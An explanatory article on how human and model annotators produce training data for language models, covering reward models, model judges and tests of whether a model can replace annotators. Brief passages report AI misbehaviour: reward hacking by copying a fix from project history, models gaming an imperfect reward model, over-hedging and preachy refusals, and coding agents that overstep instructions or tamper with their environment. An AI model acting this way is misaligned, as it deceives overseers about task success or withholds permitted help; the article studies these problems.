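# Automating data annotation for AI training, and the expert annotators that new skills require

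## What annotators do when an AI model is trained

Data annotation is producing or judging the data that developers use to train and test AI models. An annotator may draw boxes around the cars in a photograph, pick the better of two chatbot replies, or spend days writing a legal assignment and the criteria for marking it. Some annotators are generalists who need no special training, while others are experts whom companies hire for their professional or academic knowledge.

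Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in two phases. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. This phase hardly needs annotators because the correct answer is already in the text as the token that comes next.

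A pretrained model is good at continuing a text but poor at answering a question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Before any further training, it completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which researchers built from the same pretrained model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. The difference comes from post-training, the stages in which developers teach a pretrained model to carry out tasks and behave as they want. Nearly all the annotation in this field is used for post-training or for the tests that developers run alongside it.

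### Six jobs, and where each one enters

Annotators supply material for the two main methods of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, or reward.

| Job | What the annotator produces | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | A question or instruction (a prompt) | Every stage of post-training |
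| Writing demonstrations | A worked answer for the model to imitate | Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage |
| Giving preference labels | A judgment of which of two answers is better | Training a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is |
| Grading steps | A mark for each step of a solution | Training a reward model that scores reasoning as it unfolds |
| Writing rubrics | A weighted list of pass-or-fail criteria for one question | Scoring answers in reinforcement learning |
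| Building and auditing tests | A program or simulated workplace that scores attempts, or a check on one | Scoring attempts in reinforcement learning |

The same person may do several of these tasks in an afternoon, but they are worth separating because a machine that does one well may be useless at another.

### InstructGPT: forty people and a ranking screen

The first three jobs are easiest to see in InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates had to pass a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked answers the same way the researchers did.

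OpenAI wanted a model that followed instructions, but its customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3 because it was bad at following them. The contractors therefore began by writing their own. Some were for any task the contractor chose. Others paired an instruction with several examples of questions and answers, or were based on a use that somebody had described when joining OpenAI's waiting list. Contractors supplied 11,295 of the roughly 12,700 prompts in the first training set. This count slightly overstates how much they wrote, because the researchers often turned one instruction into several prompts by attaching different examples to it.

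Contractors next wrote demonstrations, the answers that the model should have given to each prompt, and supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 on them. This uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on different text. In current practice, Lambert explains, the model learns to predict only the answer. Half of the answers to contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, which is about a sentence.

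In the third job, the contractors ranked the model's answers instead of writing anything themselves. The researchers took about 33,000 prompts, most of them now from customers, had the model produce four to nine answers to each, and asked a contractor to rank the answers from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because it produces a preference label for every pair of answers, so four answers yield 6 labels and nine yield 36. The contractors' written guidance for this phase put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

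Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, so roughly one label in four might have been different if another contractor had made the choice. That level of agreement is fair for a matter of taste, and the researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other about as often.

### From preference labels to a reward

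A pile of comparisons cannot train a chatbot directly by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every new answer the model produces. The reward model fills the gap. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and alter its last layer so that it puts out a single number, r, for any answer to a given prompt. They then fit it to the annotators' choices with a formula that goes back to the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley-Terry model:

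P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the probability is close to 1 when a scores much higher than b, and one half when their scores are equal.

Suppose the reward model gives answer a a score of 2 and answer b a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose a. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose a, the penalty is about 0.31, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose b, which the model gave a probability of only 27%, the penalty is 1.31, and training pulls the scores together much more strongly. The prediction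 depends only on the gap between the scores, so 102 and 101 would have given the same prediction, and a reward of 2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another answer's reward.

After tens of thousands of such corrections, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. To test whether it had only learned the quirks of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the people they had learned from. Contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, so a reward model probably could not do much better on labels this noisy.

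Reinforcement learning can now run without annotators. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage and no human labels. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will find answers that score well but aren't what people want. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's word choices drifted too far from those of the fine-tuned version.

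The method worked well enough to change the industry. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a small InstructGPT to that GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. But InstructGPT hedged too much, and in one case gave no definite answer about what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

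### Marking the working, and building the exam

Some annotators grade the individual steps of a model's reasoning, because a preference label covers a whole answer and doesn't show which step went wrong. Checking only the final result in mathematics also misses errors, since a solution can reach the right number by a wrong argument. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), annotators marked steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution. Researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. Few jobs on the list have attracted automation so quickly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites later work that constructs step labels automatically,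 and a recent line of work that gets them from formal verification tools, which check reasoning mechanically.

Some tasks need no reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or code has to pass a set of tests, a program can score the response. Lambert dates the name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, and credits the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making it popular. Annotators no longer have to compare answers for these tasks, but others have to write the problems and the answers or tests used for scoring.

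For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people about that work, at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. They describe a task as having two parts, a prompt and a grader. The task sits inside a training environment, a simulated workplace or program in which the model can act. One environment might be a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests. Another is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates and the grader checks its choice.

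Auditors check exams of this kind for two faults. The first is a grader that passes bad work. Several interviewees named this as their top worry and called it reward hacking. The model earns a high score without doing what the task was supposed to require, for instance by looking through the software project's later history and copying the fix. The second fault is an impossible task, which is useless for training because many current methods learn by comparing attempts. If a model succeeds in two of eight attempts, training can favour whatever those two did differently, but if all eight fail or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore ask for tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. When it never succeeds, a second annotator may do a "blind solve", working on the task independently to show that a person can solve it.

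Much professional work has no such test. Nobody can write a program that recognises a good legal memo, so an expert writes a rubric and a model usually applies it. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk on the venture capital firm's site, Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, compares this to a professor writing a marking scheme. The expert has to foresee the various good ways to do the job and the dozens of ways to get it wrong. In Foody's example, lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails and files that would surround it. Models help to fill these in. The lawyers then set a question, such as one shipping company's maximum liability under a statute, and the criteria for a correct reply. Mercor runs a model on the task ten times and has people and software check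 that the scores match the quality of the work. Mercor sells all this, so Foody has an incentive to stress how difficult it is, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed say much the same about grading.

The older jobs have not disappeared. Anthropic still uses workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the technical report on its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. In adversarial testing, annotators set tasks intended to make the model misbehave.

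### From boxes to briefs

Annotation was an industry before chatbots existed. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted millions of labelled photographs, far more than Li's students could produce, and found thousands of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The collection they labelled, ImageNet, revived research on image recognition. Developers of self-driving cars then needed people to draw boxes around every vehicle and pedestrian. The journalist Josh Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, describes an annotator in Nairobi who took eight hours to label a few seconds of footage, and a manual for labelling clothes in photographs that had grown to 43 pages, with rules such as counting reflections of shirts as shirts. The work was tedious, but almost anyone could do it, and the investment firm Amplify Partners points out that it was cheap enough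 for vendors to give one image to several people and compare their answers.

Chatbots created new work for annotators without replacing the old, and in 2023 Dzieza found as many people doing routine labelling as working on chatbots. One woman in Texas talked all day to Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, picking the better of two replies, explaining her choice in writing and sometimes composing a better reply. As the replies improved, mistakes became harder for a layperson to spot, and vendors were already advertising for people who knew law, chemistry or accounting. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that the market turned decisively towards such experts going into 2024. He said some of Mercor's tasks now take a person a few hours and others up to a month. Mercor is a vendor and may emphasise its largest tasks, but even a few hours is much longer than an 18-token answer takes to write.

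More of this work is now automated. InstructGPT's fine-tuning began with about 13,000 examples, mostly written by contractors, while the Tülu 3 recipe begins with about a million, most of which other models wrote. Dzieza reports that in 2023 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI predicted that AI companies would soon spend as much on human data as on computing power, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the need for data would shrink as AI improved. Both had a financial interest, since Wang sold annotation and Altman bought it. Their disagreement also mixes the question of which of these jobs a machine can take over with the question of what new jobs appear as models learn harder skills.

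## Models that label data and compare answers

Labelling items and choosing between answers were among the first annotation jobs developers gave to language models, because each item is already a question with a short answer. A model judge is a language model that labels, compares or grades in place of a person. It usually needs no training for the job. A developer gives the model a prompt containing the item and the instructions a human annotator would have received, then uses its reply as the label.

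### From instructions to a verdict

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes a typical prompt for having a model judge summaries of Reddit posts. The prompt starts with instructions, which may be one sentence asking which summary is better or a page defining coherence, accuracy and coverage. A few worked examples may follow. The post and two summaries come next, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", which the model completes with 1 or 2.

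The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" without having it write an answer. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. A result of 0.6 and 0.4 gives more information than a vote for the first summary. To get reasons as well, they asked the model to explain which summary was better, then added its explanation to the prompt before asking for the number.

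A reward model can learn from such a soft label in almost the same way as from a person's choice. If p is the judge's probability that answer a is better, and s is the reward model's own prediction, sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), the training penalty is:

−p log(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

When a person chose a, p is 1, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. If a judge gave 0.6 instead, the penalty is lowest at s = 0.6, where the scores differ by about 0.4. A wider gap increases the penalty, so the reward model learns to give the two answers similar scores.

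### ChatGPT against crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an early and much-cited study, tested model labels without training a chatbot. Political science students labeled tweets and news articles, then ChatGPT and experienced workers on Mechanical Turk did the same tasks with the same instructions. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation, what stance it took on a US internet law, and which of fourteen policy frames it used. The students' labels served as the gold labels, the standard for judging the others. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average across 6,183 texts. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

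Part of that gap came from poor crowd work. Two crowd workers gave a text the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the students. The researchers also measured accuracy only on texts where both students had agreed, which left out the hardest cases. Even so, ChatGPT was right only 59% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet from 2023 was about content moderation. It repeatedly misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt included no example of such a tweet. The model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, so the study is less useful for judging accuracy today than for showing how far labelling costs fell.

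### Training on a model's preferences

Anthropic had already used a model judge more ambitiously, to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without asking people to compare harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those comparisons with a "constitution" of 16 principles in plain English, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

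The first stage produces demonstrations. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, so it obeyed bad requests. When someone asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They showed the model one of the principles, drawn at random, and told it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. The new answer called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated this four times for each request, then used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

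In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate model received the request, both answers and a randomly chosen principle as a multiple-choice question, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave each answer as a soft preference label. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

People still did much of the work. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model generated more to bring the total to 182,831. The researchers combined one AI harmlessness label per request with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Automation replaced only the human harmlessness labels, for which a short list of rules was a workable substitute.

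Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its refusals, while the older assistants tended to shut the conversation down. But the comparison wasn't quite fair to human labels, because Bai and colleagues had collected them under earlier instructions that tended to reward evasive answers, and now told the people judging the assistants to mark evasion down. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions, which are easier to change when a model does the labelling because people don't have to redo the labels.

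With too much training under this method, the assistant became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the judge's preference but discarded most of its confidence.

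Lee and colleagues directly compared AI and human labels on three tasks, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used a large Google model to label the data, then trained two versions of a much smaller model, one on those labels and one on human labels. They then asked people to rate the results.

| What human raters decided | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the fine-tuned baseline's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
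| Helpful reply better than the baseline's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Reply harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

The figures in brackets are estimates of what the raters would have decided if the answers had been equally long. There was no statistically significant difference between the versions trained on human and AI labels for summaries and helpful replies, but the version trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

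Lee and colleagues put the cost of a comparison at $0.06 for a model and $0.67 for a person. The first figure is the 2023 price of having GPT-4 read a prompt of about 830 tokens twice and write a short explanation each time. The second is what Google Cloud charged for a person to read about 300 words. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the model as a judge. An expert would cost far more than $0.67.

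The reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, with 74% against 79% on summaries and 68% against 76% on helpful replies, yet the language models trained with them were just as good. A reward model's score on held-out labels is therefore only a rough guide to its usefulness. The researchers also tried replacing the reward model with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, using the probability-weighted average of the ratings as the reward. When the same small model did the judging for both methods, raters preferred the summaries produced without a reward model 60% of the time. Lambert describes how developers have since extended model judges from preference labels to evaluation and to applying rubrics.

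### What sways a judge

A model's choice between two answers can depend on their order. Lee and colleagues showed their judge models each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest nearly always picked the first position and the smaller ones the second, so a developer can't apply one fixed correction to every judge. Averaging the results from both orders removes most of this bias but requires running the judge twice on each pair.

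Length is harder to deal with because it sways people too. In the same experiment, summaries from both trained versions averaged more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. When the researchers adjusted for length, the AI-trained version's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59%, so more than half of its apparent lead came from writing more. The adjustment predicts which of two equally long summaries raters would choose, and its accuracy depends on how well the researchers modeled the relationship between length and preference.

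Developers also worry that a judge model will favour answers from itself or from related models. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues built Chinese training data by having models write questions, answer them and compare the answers. They fine-tuned five small models on two versions of the data, one that began with questions from GPT-4 and one that began with questions from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then judged the results. For all five models, GPT-4o's scores favoured the GPT-4 set more than DeepSeek-V3's did. For the largest model, the judges disagreed about which version was better. GPT-4o gave the GPT-4 version 6.64 and the DeepSeek version 6.13, while DeepSeek-V3 gave them 6.27 and 6.35. Jin and colleagues did not design this as a test of favouritism, and a shared preference for certain styles could produce the same pattern, but the result is still a good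 reason to use judges from more than one model family.

Small changes to the prompt also change the labels. Lee and colleagues' judge matched human choices on 76.1% of summaries with a one-sentence instruction and 78.0% with detailed instructions and written reasoning. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without the reasoning, lowered the figure to 69.8%. Examples usually help people who are new to a task, so a developer can't assume that good guidance for annotators makes a good prompt. Varying the prompt can help. Bai and colleagues found that drawing a different principle for each comparison gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout.

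These weaknesses get worse in languages with less training data. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 Bangla comments from social media and asked 17 models to sort them into categories such as violence, harassment and not hateful. The prompt also gave the model an identity, such as a female annotator, which the researchers varied while keeping the comment the same. The labels changed with the identity and with the wording of the instructions. With a politician's identity, GPT-4o Mini scored about 42% on both F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance. Larger models were not reliably better, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was more consistent than several of them.

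Bangla speakers themselves often disagree about such comments. All 17 models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but a developer would need Bangla speakers to check.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A common way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with others. Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six models compare the same 300 pairs of answers. Any two students agreed 77% to 80% of the time, and any two models about 90% to 96% of the time. A student and a model agreed 74% to 90% of the time. One student agreed with all six models more often than with either of the other students.

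Jin and colleagues concluded that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The agreement between students and models gives some support for this, but the higher agreement among the models gives very little, because models also agree when they make the same errors. Two annotators who each pick the better answer 88% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right or both be wrong in about 79% of cases (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). Two annotators who are right only 70% of the time, but make errors on exactly the same items, will agree 100% of the time. Language models learn from much of the same web text, and often from one another's output, so they probably share many errors.

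In the extreme case, one model labels the same text twice. When Gilardi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT at a low randomness setting, its two labels matched 97% of the time on average across their tasks, including one on which it was only 59% accurate.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 items that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled, and gave the models the experts' own guidelines. Four general models averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy when asked for a direct answer. The best reached 86.5% on one legal dataset, but none got above 47% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average of all four. Two models trained to reason at length did slightly better, but only one of them beat the best general model by a statistically significant margin, and on only two of the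 five datasets.

The researchers then let three models discuss each disputed item for up to two rounds. Each model saw the others' labels and reasons and could revise its own. Afterwards the models agreed almost perfectly and were somewhat more accurate, but they still missed items that one of them had labelled correctly at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether right or wrong, while the other models changed theirs more readily but not always for the better. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's would probably score higher. Even a unanimous panel's labels would still need checking against gold labels before anyone could trust them, and deciding how many gold labels are enough is a separate statistical problem.

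### Dividing the items between people and models

If model judges are cheap but imperfect, it makes sense to have people label a small, trusted set and use it to steer the models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI did this on a large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, many with labels of doubtful quality.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People produced the gold labels under a strict protocol. They could use search engines to check facts and AI models to run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. Models labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones to find its weak spots. They pulled eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool for every gold pair it got wrong, and fewer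 for each pair it got right, depending on its confidence. For a correct prediction made with 90% confidence, they pulled one. Several models then labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage was fully automated. Two reward models, one from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels, filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The researchers kept the existing label when the first model was confident in it and sent doubtful pairs to model judges. About 26 million pairs were left after filtering.

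A reward model with 8 billion weights trained on the result averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison had 70 billion weights and scored 73.8, and GPT-4o used as a judge scored 70.4. In further experiments, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the process and concluded that the human labels and the protocol mattered, as well as the quantity of data. People labelled only a small fraction of the pairs, but their labels determined which pairs the models processed and which examples the models followed.

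### Training without human labels

A further step is to drop the gold labels too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, started from the idea that a pretrained model has already absorbed concepts such as truth and helpfulness from human writing. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model as a whole, using this score:

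U = α × (sum of log P(label | item, all other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The number α sets the weight of this term. The second term penalises sets of labels that break a simple rule, for instance by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this penalty, the search can settle on giving every item the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

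The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it doesn't get stuck with an early mistake, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on these labels and compared them with models trained on gold labels. The first group scored 77.0% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, against 78.1% with gold labels, and 90.9% at spotting common misconceptions, against 92.0%. At judging which of two chatbot replies was better, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for models trained on individual annotators' labels. The team also built a reward model without human labels and used it to train a version of Claude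 4 Sonnet. On average, this version matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models, rather than people, did the scoring.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain why such labels can work. It treats the pretrained model as a summary of its training data, so that the labels to which the model gives high joint probability are the simplest explanation available. Choosing them protects against overfitting to a small labelled set. The paper classes the whole process as semi-supervised, since pretraining relied on an enormous amount of human writing.

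The approach fails when the developer wants something that isn't a concept that stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by pretending to like only poems that mention the sun. They told the algorithm only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. They expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that it has understood them.

A few human labels can fix some of these failures if they go to the right items. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used the same algorithm to predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions. The researchers supplied human answers to the four questions on which the model was least confident, fixed those answers in place and ran the search again. Among the three groups with the worst predictions, accuracy rose by up to 33%, with the largest gain for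 Nigeria. For other groups, the extra labels made no statistically significant difference.

This kind of routing depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong, which it isn't always. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods on data chosen to be difficult. All of them did worse when some feature other than truth stood out in the text, and some did worse when one label was much more common than the other. They were also often overconfident on questions of value that have no settled answer. Combining several predictors helped only partly. Earlier tests used tidier datasets and may have overstated how well the methods work. A developer with no gold labels could miss these failures.

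### Estimating what a group thinks

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that, for questions of opinion, a model can be a better instrument than the human labels that have so far been the standard. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of women would find a comment toxic. One woman's answer honestly reports her own view but is a poor estimate of the average. If the true share is 30%, a single yes or no has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Averaging five women's answers reduces that to 0.042. A model that estimates the share directly and misses by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, slightly lower than the error from asking five women.

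More generally, the expected squared error of an average over k estimates is:

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here V is how much individual estimates vary and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. A model's answers to the same question vary little, so models have an advantage when k is small, but asking them again adds little. People's own answers vary a lot but are right on average, so the average of enough of them will eventually be more accurate than the models' estimate.

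Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' ratings. The models also estimated the group's view more accurately than individual people did, including people who belonged to the group. InstructGPT's developers had only one person label most comparisons. On matters of taste, a model's estimate looks most attractive in cases like this.

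The argument concerns only a group's average answer, which doesn't show how divided the group is. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups that appear rarely in their training text. They also found that letting a model reason at length could make its estimates worse, because it began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. Whether a label should change with the annotator's stated identity depends on the developer's goal. Hasan and colleagues counted such changes as bias because they wanted one correct label for each comment, but someone estimating how different groups react would want the label to change. If a group has a right to be consulted about how an AI system treats it, developers still need to ask the group, even when a model can predict its opinion accurately.

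## How to tell whether a model can replace an annotator

Before handing a labelling job to a model, a developer has to compare its labels with human labels on a sample of items. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two agree, but this can be very misleading when one label is rare.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies and an expert finds 20 of them wrong. Three model judges check the same replies, and each agrees with the expert on 980.

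| Judge | Wrong replies caught (of 20) | Good replies flagged | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.66 |

Judge A passes everything and is useless. Judge C catches every error, at the price of 20 false alarms. Cohen's kappa separates them by discounting the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

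kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. The expert passes 98% of replies and judge C passes 96%, so p_e is 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.04, or about 0.942. For judge A, p_e is 0.98, so its agreement with the expert is no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which would give a kappa of about 0.46 if either answer in a pair was equally likely to win.

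Kappa can also mislead when a label is rare, because a handful of items can decide the result. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving file reading. For tampering with the system environment, which the agents hardly ever did, kappa was −0.01 even though raw agreement was high. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly zero between two people on some sets of items because one of them had given every item the same label. The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. But AC1 is about 0.98 for all three judges in the table, including the useless one. For a rare label, it is more informative to collect extra examples and report how many the judge catches and how many false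 alarms it raises.

### The alternative annotator test

No agreement statistic shows how much agreement is enough. People also disagree with each other, so a fair standard for a model is how well another person would have done. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this standard in a procedure that gives a yes or no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

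In this test, the researcher first holds out one annotator. For each item, the researcher then counts how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the held-out annotator, and how many gave the same label as the model. The one with more matches wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. For numerical ratings, the one whose rating is closer to the remaining annotators' ratings wins.

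Suppose three experts and a model label the same 100 items, and one expert is held out for comparison with the model. The held-out expert is closer to the other two experts on 12 items, the model is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. The held-out expert therefore does at least as well as the model on 92 items, and the model does at least as well as the held-out expert on 88.

The model is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's score. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the person's 92% drops to 72%, which the model's 88% beats. A paired t-test then checks whether that result could be due to chance. Here the person leads the model by 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. That lead is about 3.6 standard errors below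 the 20 points allowed, so the model wins against this expert. With an allowance of 0.1, the lead would be only 1.3 standard errors below the limit, and the model would not win.

The researcher repeats the comparison with each annotator held out in turn and corrects for running several related tests. The model's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, and it passes if that rate is at least one half. With three experts, it must beat at least two.

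When Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on ten datasets, nearly every model failed below 0.05 and nearly every model passed above 0.3. Their suggested values make the test most lenient when human annotators are most expensive. That makes sense when weighing costs against benefits, but a model that passes against experts may still be noticeably worse than they are. When a developer can afford only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the model or a group of cheaper annotators comes closer to that expert's labels.

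With simple prompts, at least one of the six models tested passed on eight of the ten datasets, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the total to nine. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features involving colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. When one label dominates, a model can pass just by using that label often. People rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time, and a small Mistral model passed mainly because it gave the top score about as often, even though its ratings hardly correlated with theirs. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

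Their test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when thousands of crowd workers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each and measures how well they agree. It then swaps one of the three for the model's label and measures again. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, the swap increases disagreement by less than a tenth.

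The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. With the standard prompt, every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews and none passed at judging persuasion. One image collection had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

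A pass means little when people barely agree among themselves. In simulations, a model giving random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale similar to kappa. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that, so the test is of little use for some of the comparisons that reward models learn from.

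### Correcting model labels with gold labels

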